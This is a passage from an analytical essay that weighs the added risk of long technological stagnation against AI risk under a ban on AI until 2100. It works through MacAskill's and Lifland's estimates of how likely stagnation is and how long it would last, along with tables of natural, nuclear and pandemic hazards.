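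How capable AI is when the pause starts also matters. Systems already in use can go on causing harm, so Gan counts them as a source of state risk that a pause doesn't stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model in which this risk falls during a pause as safety knowledge grows. A pause that starts before dangerous systems exist avoids this risk altogether, but gives up the faster safety research that Bostrom expects once the finished system is available.

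Gains as fast as those in Gan's scenario would be a reason to wait a year or two, not a century. A very long wait makes sense only if the problem is hard enough to need generations of work and people can still make progress on it without building the technology.

### The hazards that would remain

Which row of the table is closest to the truth depends on the dangers a stagnant world would face. Natural disasters are the smallest of these. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, or about 0.01% a century. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that humanity must either make AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit", but at that rate the wait would probably be very long.

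In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. These add up to about 3.6%, most of it from pandemics. Ord assumed that biotechnology would keep advancing, so the figure for a world with today's biotechnology should be lower, though probably still above 0.3%. These are one person's judgments, but they suggest that the 1% row is more realistic than the 10% row.

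Engineered pandemics could become more likely for some time after research stopped, because existing knowledge would keep spreading. In 2018, Canadian scientists published their method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Few people could do this now, but more could after another fifty years of training and cheaper equipment. Defences would spread too. Without new discoveries, companies could screen every DNA order, and builders could fit better air filters in schools and hospitals. Whether these measures would keep up with the threat depends more on money and organization than on invention.

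The risk of nuclear war would remain as long as countries kept their nuclear weapons. It might grow if stagnant economies left countries fighting over a fixed amount of wealth, or shrink if ageing societies were less willing to go to war.

Resource depletion is more likely to fade, at least if the population shrinks. A reserve that would last eight billion people 200 years would last one billion people 1,600 years at the same use per person. People already know how to build solar panels and nuclear reactors, so stagnation today need not lead to the fuel shortage that would have threatened a world stuck in the 1920s. Climate change would probably ease too, but slowly, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries.

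Stopping all research would prevent dangers that depend on new inventions, but deferring only AI would not. In 2024, 38 scientists warned against making "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, because immune systems might not recognise them. Nobody can make these bacteria yet. A ban on AI might delay the work, but biologists could continue it and might succeed before anyone had a defence. The hazard in a world that deferred only AI could therefore rise or fall with progress in other fields, whereas it stays fixed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's stagnant world.

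### Recovery from collapse

A nuclear war or pandemic could destroy modern civilization and still leave survivors, so the existential hazard from such events is the product of two numbers:

*existential hazard = chance of collapse × chance of never recovering*

Suppose, for illustration, that a civilization-destroying war has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year. The chance of one within a century is about 39%. If survivors would fail to recover from one such war in fifty, the existential risk is about 0.8% per century.

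A smaller population would have fewer survivors after a disaster. One that killed 99.9% of people would leave about eight million today, but only one million if the population had already shrunk to a billion. Either group would be large enough to avoid dying out from inbreeding or bad luck, provided the survivors were not scattered too thinly. The smaller group would mainly need longer to regrow. If the population grew 1% a year, starting with an eighth as many people would delay recovery by about 200 years. At 0.1% a year, closer to the rate before industrialization, the delay would be about 2,000 years.

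These figures depend on births recovering. A society with 1.5 children per woman would keep shrinking after a collapse unless people started having larger families. They might, since poor farming societies have usually had high birth rates.

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in a few years, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. Encouragingly, Europeans kept their mills, ploughs and books, and Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type about a century later. A modern collapse could do more damage, however, because industries now depend on suppliers on the other side of the world, as few medieval crafts did.

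A rich society can store more food and keep spare equipment, which helps in the first few years after a catastrophe, but a poorer one may have more people who know how to farm without imported fuel and fertilizer. If people kept burning coal during a long stagnation, survivors would have less easily mined coal for a second industrial revolution. They would, however, find enormous amounts of refined steel and copper in abandoned cities, and reusing that metal is much easier than mining and smelting ore.

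If a smaller and poorer world were twice as likely never to recover, the hazard in the illustration would rise from 0.8% to about 1.6% a century. For a 100-year wait that starts with a transition risk of 20%, this would lower the break-even level by less than one percentage point.

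## Estimates of how likely and how long stagnation would be

These dangers matter only in proportion to how likely stagnation is and how long it would last. Few people have given numerical estimates of either. The fullest public disagreement is between William MacAskill and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who in 2022 gave probabilities of 35% and 5%, respectively, for the same outcome.

### MacAskill's 35% and Lifland's 5%

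The notes to What We Owe The Future divide the possible paths of the world economy up to 2100 into four.

| Path | MacAskill's credence |
|---|---|
| Growth slower than in the past century, "tending towards stagnation" | 35% |
| Faster-than-exponential growth, perhaps driven by AI | 30% |
| Continued growth of about 2–4% a year | 25% |
| A catastrophe that leaves billions dead | 10% |

MacAskill thinks other people could reasonably hold very different views, admits that some of the claims are vague, and expected to disagree with several of his own figures by the time the book came out. He also says he thinks stagnation is more likely than Toby Ord does.

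MacAskill's first path is broader than strict stagnation, since an economy growing 1.5% a year might fit it. Total GDP can also stay flat while technology improves, for example if the population shrinks 1% a year while income per person rises 1% a year. So on his view, the chance of strict stagnation this century should be somewhat below 35%.

Lifland put the chance of MacAskill's first path at 5%. He also collected forecasts from five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that recruits mainly for past accuracy. Their answers ranged from 1% to 10%, and the combined figure was 5%. Lifland was one of the five, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks.

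His main reason is that he gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 unless a catastrophe came first, which leaves at most 20% for stagnation. This assumes that transformative AI and stagnation can't happen together. That is true by definition if "transformative" means that AI greatly speeds up growth, but growth could stay slow even with very capable AI if there were bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy.

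Lifland also expects other technologies to help. Human cloning and genetic enhancement are already feasible or nearly so, and he thinks taboos are the main obstacle. If stagnation looked likely, some countries would probably try these technologies, because success might make them world powers. This argument is stronger against a stagnation of several centuries than against slow growth in 2100. A child born through such a programme in 2050 would start a research career in about 2075, and one country would need a great many such children to offset the decline in researchers everywhere else.

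Finally, he thinks GDP misses so much of the value of software and the internet that true productivity growth may have risen 5- to 50-fold since 1800 without showing up in the figures. But if research productivity has fallen 500-fold since then, as MacAskill estimates, a correction of that size would still leave a 10- to 100-fold fall. Lifland thought in an early draft that research productivity might not have fallen at all, but he accepted that it had after discussing it with other people.

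### How much of the gap comes from AI

The chance of stagnation is the product of two others:

*P(stagnation) = P(no transformative AI) × P(stagnation, given no transformative AI)*

MacAskill didn't state a probability for transformative AI, so Lifland derived one by adding MacAskill's 30% for faster-than-exponential growth to the 3% he gave separately to a takeover by misaligned AI. The total of 33% leaves 67% for worlds without transformative AI, and MacAskill's 35% for stagnation is about 52% of that 67%. Lifland himself gives 20% to worlds without transformative AI and 5% to stagnation, so his equivalent figure is 25%.

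The table combines each man's view of AI with each man's view of a world without it. The two mixed entries are arithmetic.

| | AI as likely as MacAskill thought (33%) | AI as likely as Lifland thought (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation 52% likely without AI | 35% | 10% |
| Stagnation 25% likely without AI | 17% | 5% |

Changing only the probability of AI lowers MacAskill's 35% to 10%, while changing only the other probability lowers it to 17%. AI timelines therefore account for more than half of the sevenfold gap.

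The 52% is approximate because it depends on what counts as a world without AI. Among worlds that also avoid a major catastrophe, MacAskill's figures imply 35 out of 60, or 58%.

In 2022, a probability of 33% was defensible but low. The What We Owe The Future notes cite one forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, who could see herself giving transformative AI anywhere from a 60% to a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They also cite surveys in which the average expert gave at least a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence was more than a century away.

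### Estimates by Davidson and a survey of experts

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers both stagnation and explosive growth (more than 30% a year) plausible, based on the same kind of growth model that Jones uses.

In a shorter article for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, he gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years. He gave explosive growth at least a 10% chance. He calculated the 10% by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough by a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth.

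An economy that doubles every 50 years grows about 1.4% a year, roughly half as fast as the world economy does now. Davidson's 25% and MacAskill's 35% are therefore similar in size and meaning, but neither is an estimate of the chance that progress nearly stops.

Davidson also reports a survey that asked experts to forecast growth in income per person up to 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If those numbers describe a normal distribution, the chance of average growth below 1% works out to about 16%, and the chance of average growth below zero to about 3%. For comparison, growth that fell steadily from 2% today to zero in 2100 would average 1%.

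The survey is weak evidence about either extreme. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. They saw growth figures only for the twentieth century, when growth was fairly steady, and nobody asked them specifically about explosive growth.

Jones's growth model supports MacAskill's estimate of 52% better than Lifland's 25%, at least for slow growth. In that model, growth falls from 2% to about 0.5% within 50 years if the number of researchers stays constant. Without AI, slow growth in 2100 is therefore the expected result unless the number of researchers keeps rising for most of the century.

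Crooked Timber warns against relying on the model in this way. Jones himself wrote that "the results in this paper are not a forecast", and listed several developments that could lead to a different future, including AI and an end to deaths from ageing. Small errors in a model also grow over very long periods. This weakens estimates of how long stagnation would last more than estimates for 2100, because the slowdown over the next few decades follows mainly from falling research productivity, which economists have measured.

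### Why a ban differs from a failure to build AI

The chance of stagnation in a world without transformative AI is a first approximation to its chance under a ban that lasts until 2100. Subtracting the chance of stagnation without a ban gives the added risk (arithmetic):

- MacAskill: 52% − 35% = 17 percentage points
- Lifland: 25% − 5% = 20 percentage points

The two men's estimates of how likely stagnation was differed by a factor of seven, but their figures imply that a ban on AI would add almost the same risk, because two differences between them nearly cancel. MacAskill thought a world without AI was more likely to stagnate, which makes a ban more dangerous. He also thought AI was less likely to arrive and prevent stagnation, so a ban would make less difference.

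But a world that bans AI differs from one that fails to build it. If nobody has built transformative AI by 2100, the likely reasons include a shortage of researchers, a lack of money or a long war, any of which would slow other technologies too. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the worlds without AI lack it because research in general has largely stopped, and that 80% of these stagnate. In the other half, only AI proved too hard, and 20% stagnate. The overall rate of stagnation is then 50%, but a ban imposed on a world with healthy research would carry a risk nearer 20%.

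Governments that had banned AI could also lift the ban if growth slowed alarmingly, and use what earlier researchers had learned. A world that had tried and failed to build AI would not have that option. For both reasons, the estimates of 52% and 25% probably overstate the chance of stagnation under a ban, and they are even less reliable as a guide to how long stagnation would last.

The figures may also be too low. A ban might restrict chips and software that other fields need. Lifland's 25% depends partly on countries competing to adopt genetic enhancement, and governments that cooperated well enough to stop AI might stop that too. His figure is the less suitable of the two for a tightly enforced worldwide ban, though it could fit a looser agreement that left countries competing in everything else.

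### How long stagnation would last

MacAskill argues that the expected length of a stagnation is more than 1,000 years. He gives an example in which it lasts only a couple of centuries with 90% probability and ten thousand years with 10% probability. Taking "a couple" as exactly two, the expected length is

*0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years*

The example is meant to persuade readers who think a long stagnation unlikely. It isn't MacAskill's own forecast.

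Lifland expects stagnation to last 600 years on average and puts the chance that it lasts ten thousand years or more below 2%. If the chance is exactly 2% and such a stagnation lasts ten thousand years, it contributes 200 of the 600 years. The other 98% of cases must then average about 400 years, twice as long as the short stagnations in MacAskill's example. So Lifland and MacAskill disagree mainly about the very long cases.

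A ten-thousand-year stagnation would need a cause that keeps holding progress back through hundreds of generations, because bad luck alone would be very unlikely to make an ordinary stagnation last that long. If a stagnant world had an even chance of restarting growth in each century, the chance that it would stay stuck for a hundred centuries would be about one in 10³⁰. For that chance to be 10%, the probability of restarting would have to be only about 2.3% a century, and for it to be 2%, about 3.8%.

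The first possible cause of lasting stagnation that MacAskill gives is a uniform world culture. If that culture turned against technology, there might be no country that thought differently and could restart progress. A world government opposed to science would make a restart even harder.

Lifland gives a less than 5% chance that the world becomes uniform and stays so for thousands of years. He thinks cultures still vary a good deal, and that a government could hardly enforce uniformity for that long without transformative technology, which a stagnant world would lack. History supports his view, since no state has lasted even half of the roughly 12,000 years since farming began. However, governments today have cameras, phone records and facial recognition, which no earlier empire had. A worldwide AI ban would also require some of the institutions that Lifland considers unlikely to arise otherwise,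 such as an international body able to inspect and punish. Those institutions need not make the whole culture uniform, but they could prevent any country from using AI to restart growth.

Population decline is another possible cause of stagnation. Lifland finds this more convincing but thinks it largely repeats the argument about culture. Population would keep falling everywhere only if no group kept a high birth rate, which is most likely in a culturally uniform world. Adding separate estimates of the two risks would therefore count many of the same scenarios twice.

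Lifland considers repeated catastrophes the most plausible cause of a very long stagnation. Each time the world began to recover, another war or pandemic would set it back. He notes that this fits awkwardly with MacAskill's four paths, where stagnation and catastrophe are separate. Stagnation of this kind would also need different remedies, such as refuges and better defences against pandemics, which a society could build whether or not it deferred AI.

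At MacAskill's own rates, catastrophes would be too rare to have this effect. He puts the chance of a catastrophe that returns the world to preindustrial technology at about 1% this century. If that rate continued, one would happen on average every ten thousand years. At 10% a century, a catastrophe that killed billions would happen about once in a thousand years.

However, a first collapse would be evidence that the true rate is higher. The What We Owe The Future notes give an example in which someone is 90% confident that the chance of collapse is 1% a century and 10% confident that it is 40%. The overall chance is about 5%. If civilization then collapses, the probability that the 40% rate is correct rises from 10% to 82% by Bayes' theorem, and the chance of a second collapse within a century of recovery becomes about 33%. At that rate, collapses would come about every three centuries,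 often enough to keep a slowly recovering world from advancing much further. The result depends heavily on the invented 40%, and MacAskill says that more realistic assumptions would produce a smaller change.

### The combined risk

Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that stagnation would end in an existential catastrophe. For the hazard rate, MacAskill's notes put the total risk that civilization ends this century, excluding AI takeover, at between 0.1% and 1%. Excluding AI takeover is appropriate because a stagnant world would not have AI capable of it. The range includes dangers from technology not yet invented, so it may be slightly too high for a world that has stopped inventing.

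If the hazard is h per century, the loss in MacAskill's example is

*loss = 0.9 × [1 − (1 − h)²] + 0.1 × [1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰]*

Each exponent is a number of centuries. At 0.1% a century, the short stagnations contribute 0.18 percentage points and the long ones 0.95, for a total of about 1.1%. At 1% a century, the short ones contribute 1.8 points and the long ones 6.3, for a total of about 8.1%.

The table compares this with two other assumptions about how long stagnation would last. The last row uses the version of Lifland's view worked out above, with a 98% chance of about 400 years and a 2% chance of 10,000 years. All the losses are calculated from these assumptions.

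| Assumed length | Expected length | Loss at 0.1% a century | Loss at 1% a century | Share of loss from ten-thousand-year cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 200 years | 200 years | 0.2% | 2.0% | none |
| MacAskill's example | 1,180 years | 1.1% | 8.1% | about 80% |
| Fitted to Lifland | 600 years | 0.6% | 5.2% | 25–30% |

In MacAskill's example, about four-fifths of the danger comes from the one case in ten in which stagnation lasts ten thousand years. This case also has the least evidence behind it. Removing it cuts the loss by a factor of four to six.

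The calculation also assumes a constant hazard, so it overstates the danger of a long stagnation if people slowly make their existing technology safer.

Multiplying the losses in MacAskill's example by the 25–52% chance of stagnation without AI gives an expected loss of between 0.3% and 4%. This range overstates the loss from deferral because it includes stagnation that would have happened without a ban. Counting only the added risk of 17 to 20 percentage points gives about 0.2% to 1.6%. Without the ten-thousand-year cases, the added loss would be between 0.03% and 0.4%.

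How much 1.6% matters depends on how dangerous AI is. MacAskill put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at about 3%. On his figures, leaving aside other downsides of waiting, a ban until 2100 would have to prevent between about 7% and 47% of that risk to offset the added risk of stagnation. Lifland put the chance of a takeover at 35%, so preventing less than 5% of it would be enough. Their disagreement about AI takeover therefore affects the decision far more than their disagreement about stagnation.

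These comparisons still assume that a chosen stagnation would last as long as any other. The loss would be smaller if people could lift the ban once they saw the damage, but it could be larger if enforcing the ban made a ten-thousand-year stagnation more likely. In MacAskill's example, raising the chance of such a stagnation from 10% to 20% would nearly double the loss.

### What has changed since 2022

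MacAskill praised Lifland's criticism at the time but said he was too busy to reply fully. By his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had moved much closer to Lifland's views on AI and took seriously the idea that it would bring at least a century of technological progress in a decade. In another 80,000 Hours interview about a year later, he expected AI's role to grow until "essentially the whole economy is automated".

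By the 2025 interview, his worry about the speed of progress had reversed. He expected progress to be too fast for human institutions and recommended slowing it. He thought economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace, which is several times faster than today's but far slower than the explosive growth he considers possible. Slowing AI to that pace would be very different from stopping it for a century.

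Lifland has gone further in the same direction. In 2022 he gave only a 10–15% chance of transformative AI within ten years. He later joined the AI Futures Project and co-wrote its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), in which AI systems take over most AI research within about two years.

If MacAskill kept his 52% estimate for the chance of stagnation without AI but raised his probability of AI by 2100 from 33% to 90%, his overall chance of stagnation would drop from 35% to about 5%. A ban on AI until 2100 would then add about 47 percentage points to the risk (52 minus 5), instead of 17 (52 minus 35).

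The 52% should probably be lower now too, however, because MacAskill gave it before language models became common research tools, and a ban on more advanced systems need not remove the existing ones. If the figure for a world without further AI were 35%, a ban would still add about 31 points, which is a large increase and would account for most of the stagnation risk in a world with a ban.

These figures apply only to a ban that lasts for the rest of the century, not to a pause of a year or two.

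### What the estimates are worth

Nobody can score forecasts of whether the world will stagnate this century until about 2100, or forecasts of how long stagnation would last until much later. Even the outcome in 2100 may be only weak evidence of who was right. MacAskill put the chance of stagnation at 35% and Lifland put it at 5%. If the world doesn't stagnate, someone who began equally confident in both forecasts should be only 59% confident in Lifland's. If it does, the result would favour MacAskill's by seven to one.

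Good forecasters earn their records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and it isn't clear how much of this skill carries over to questions about a century. MacAskill says superforecasters, the people with outstanding records, tend not to share his present views on AI. They usually start from what he calls the "outside view", which is based on how similar things have gone before. An "inside view" is based on the causes at work in the particular case. MacAskill has informally compared the two since 2017 and thinks the inside view did better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He wishes he had kept a proper record, since it is easy to remember the successes of people one agrees with.

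The outside view is ambiguous here too. Davidson points out that income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests neither stagnation nor explosive growth. But over 10,000 years, the growth of the world economy has sped up. The growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred more to reach 3%. One simple curve fitted to that history predicts infinite world output in 2047. Stagnation would break with both trends, so the case for it rests almost entirely on an inside view about falling birth rates and ideas getting harder to find.

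Precise figures can also reflect different kinds of judgment. After talking to people who had reviewed his draft, Lifland concluded that MacAskill's numbers were close to MacAskill's own independent impressions, with little adjustment for the views of people who disagreed with him. Lifland tried to make that adjustment in his own numbers, which may explain part of the gap between 35% and 5%.

Lifland said he was 95% confident that 35% was too high, meaning that a large group of very reasonable people, given a thousand years to think about today's evidence, would probably settle on something lower. One reader pointed out that a low estimate can be sensible even if it is probably too high. For example, 3% is the right estimate for someone who sees a 90% chance that further thought would bring it to zero and a 10% chance that it would bring it to 30%. Lifland's 5% could be right in the same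 way, so it would be a mistake to round it down to zero just because it is probably too high.

Another reader worried that people anchor on speculative numbers and keep repeating them. Lifland agreed that this happens, but thought the remedy was to show how easily the numbers could change. For example, he first put the chance of an AI takeover at 44%, from a calculation meant to multiply six probabilities, and lowered it to 40%. After more than 200 votes and about 30 comments, a reader noticed that he had left out one of the six. Lifland adopted the correct product, 35%, and added that he could imagine ending up anywhere between 10% and 90%.

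The steps behind an estimate are easier to check than the estimate itself. Lifland's forecast for AI within ten years can be checked in 2032, and national statistics show every year whether births are recovering and whether the number of researchers is still rising. A forecaster who states these steps can change one without redoing the rest, as the table of AI probabilities does. The chance that a stagnation would last ten thousand years can't be checked in this way, and it accounts for most of the loss in MacAskill's example.
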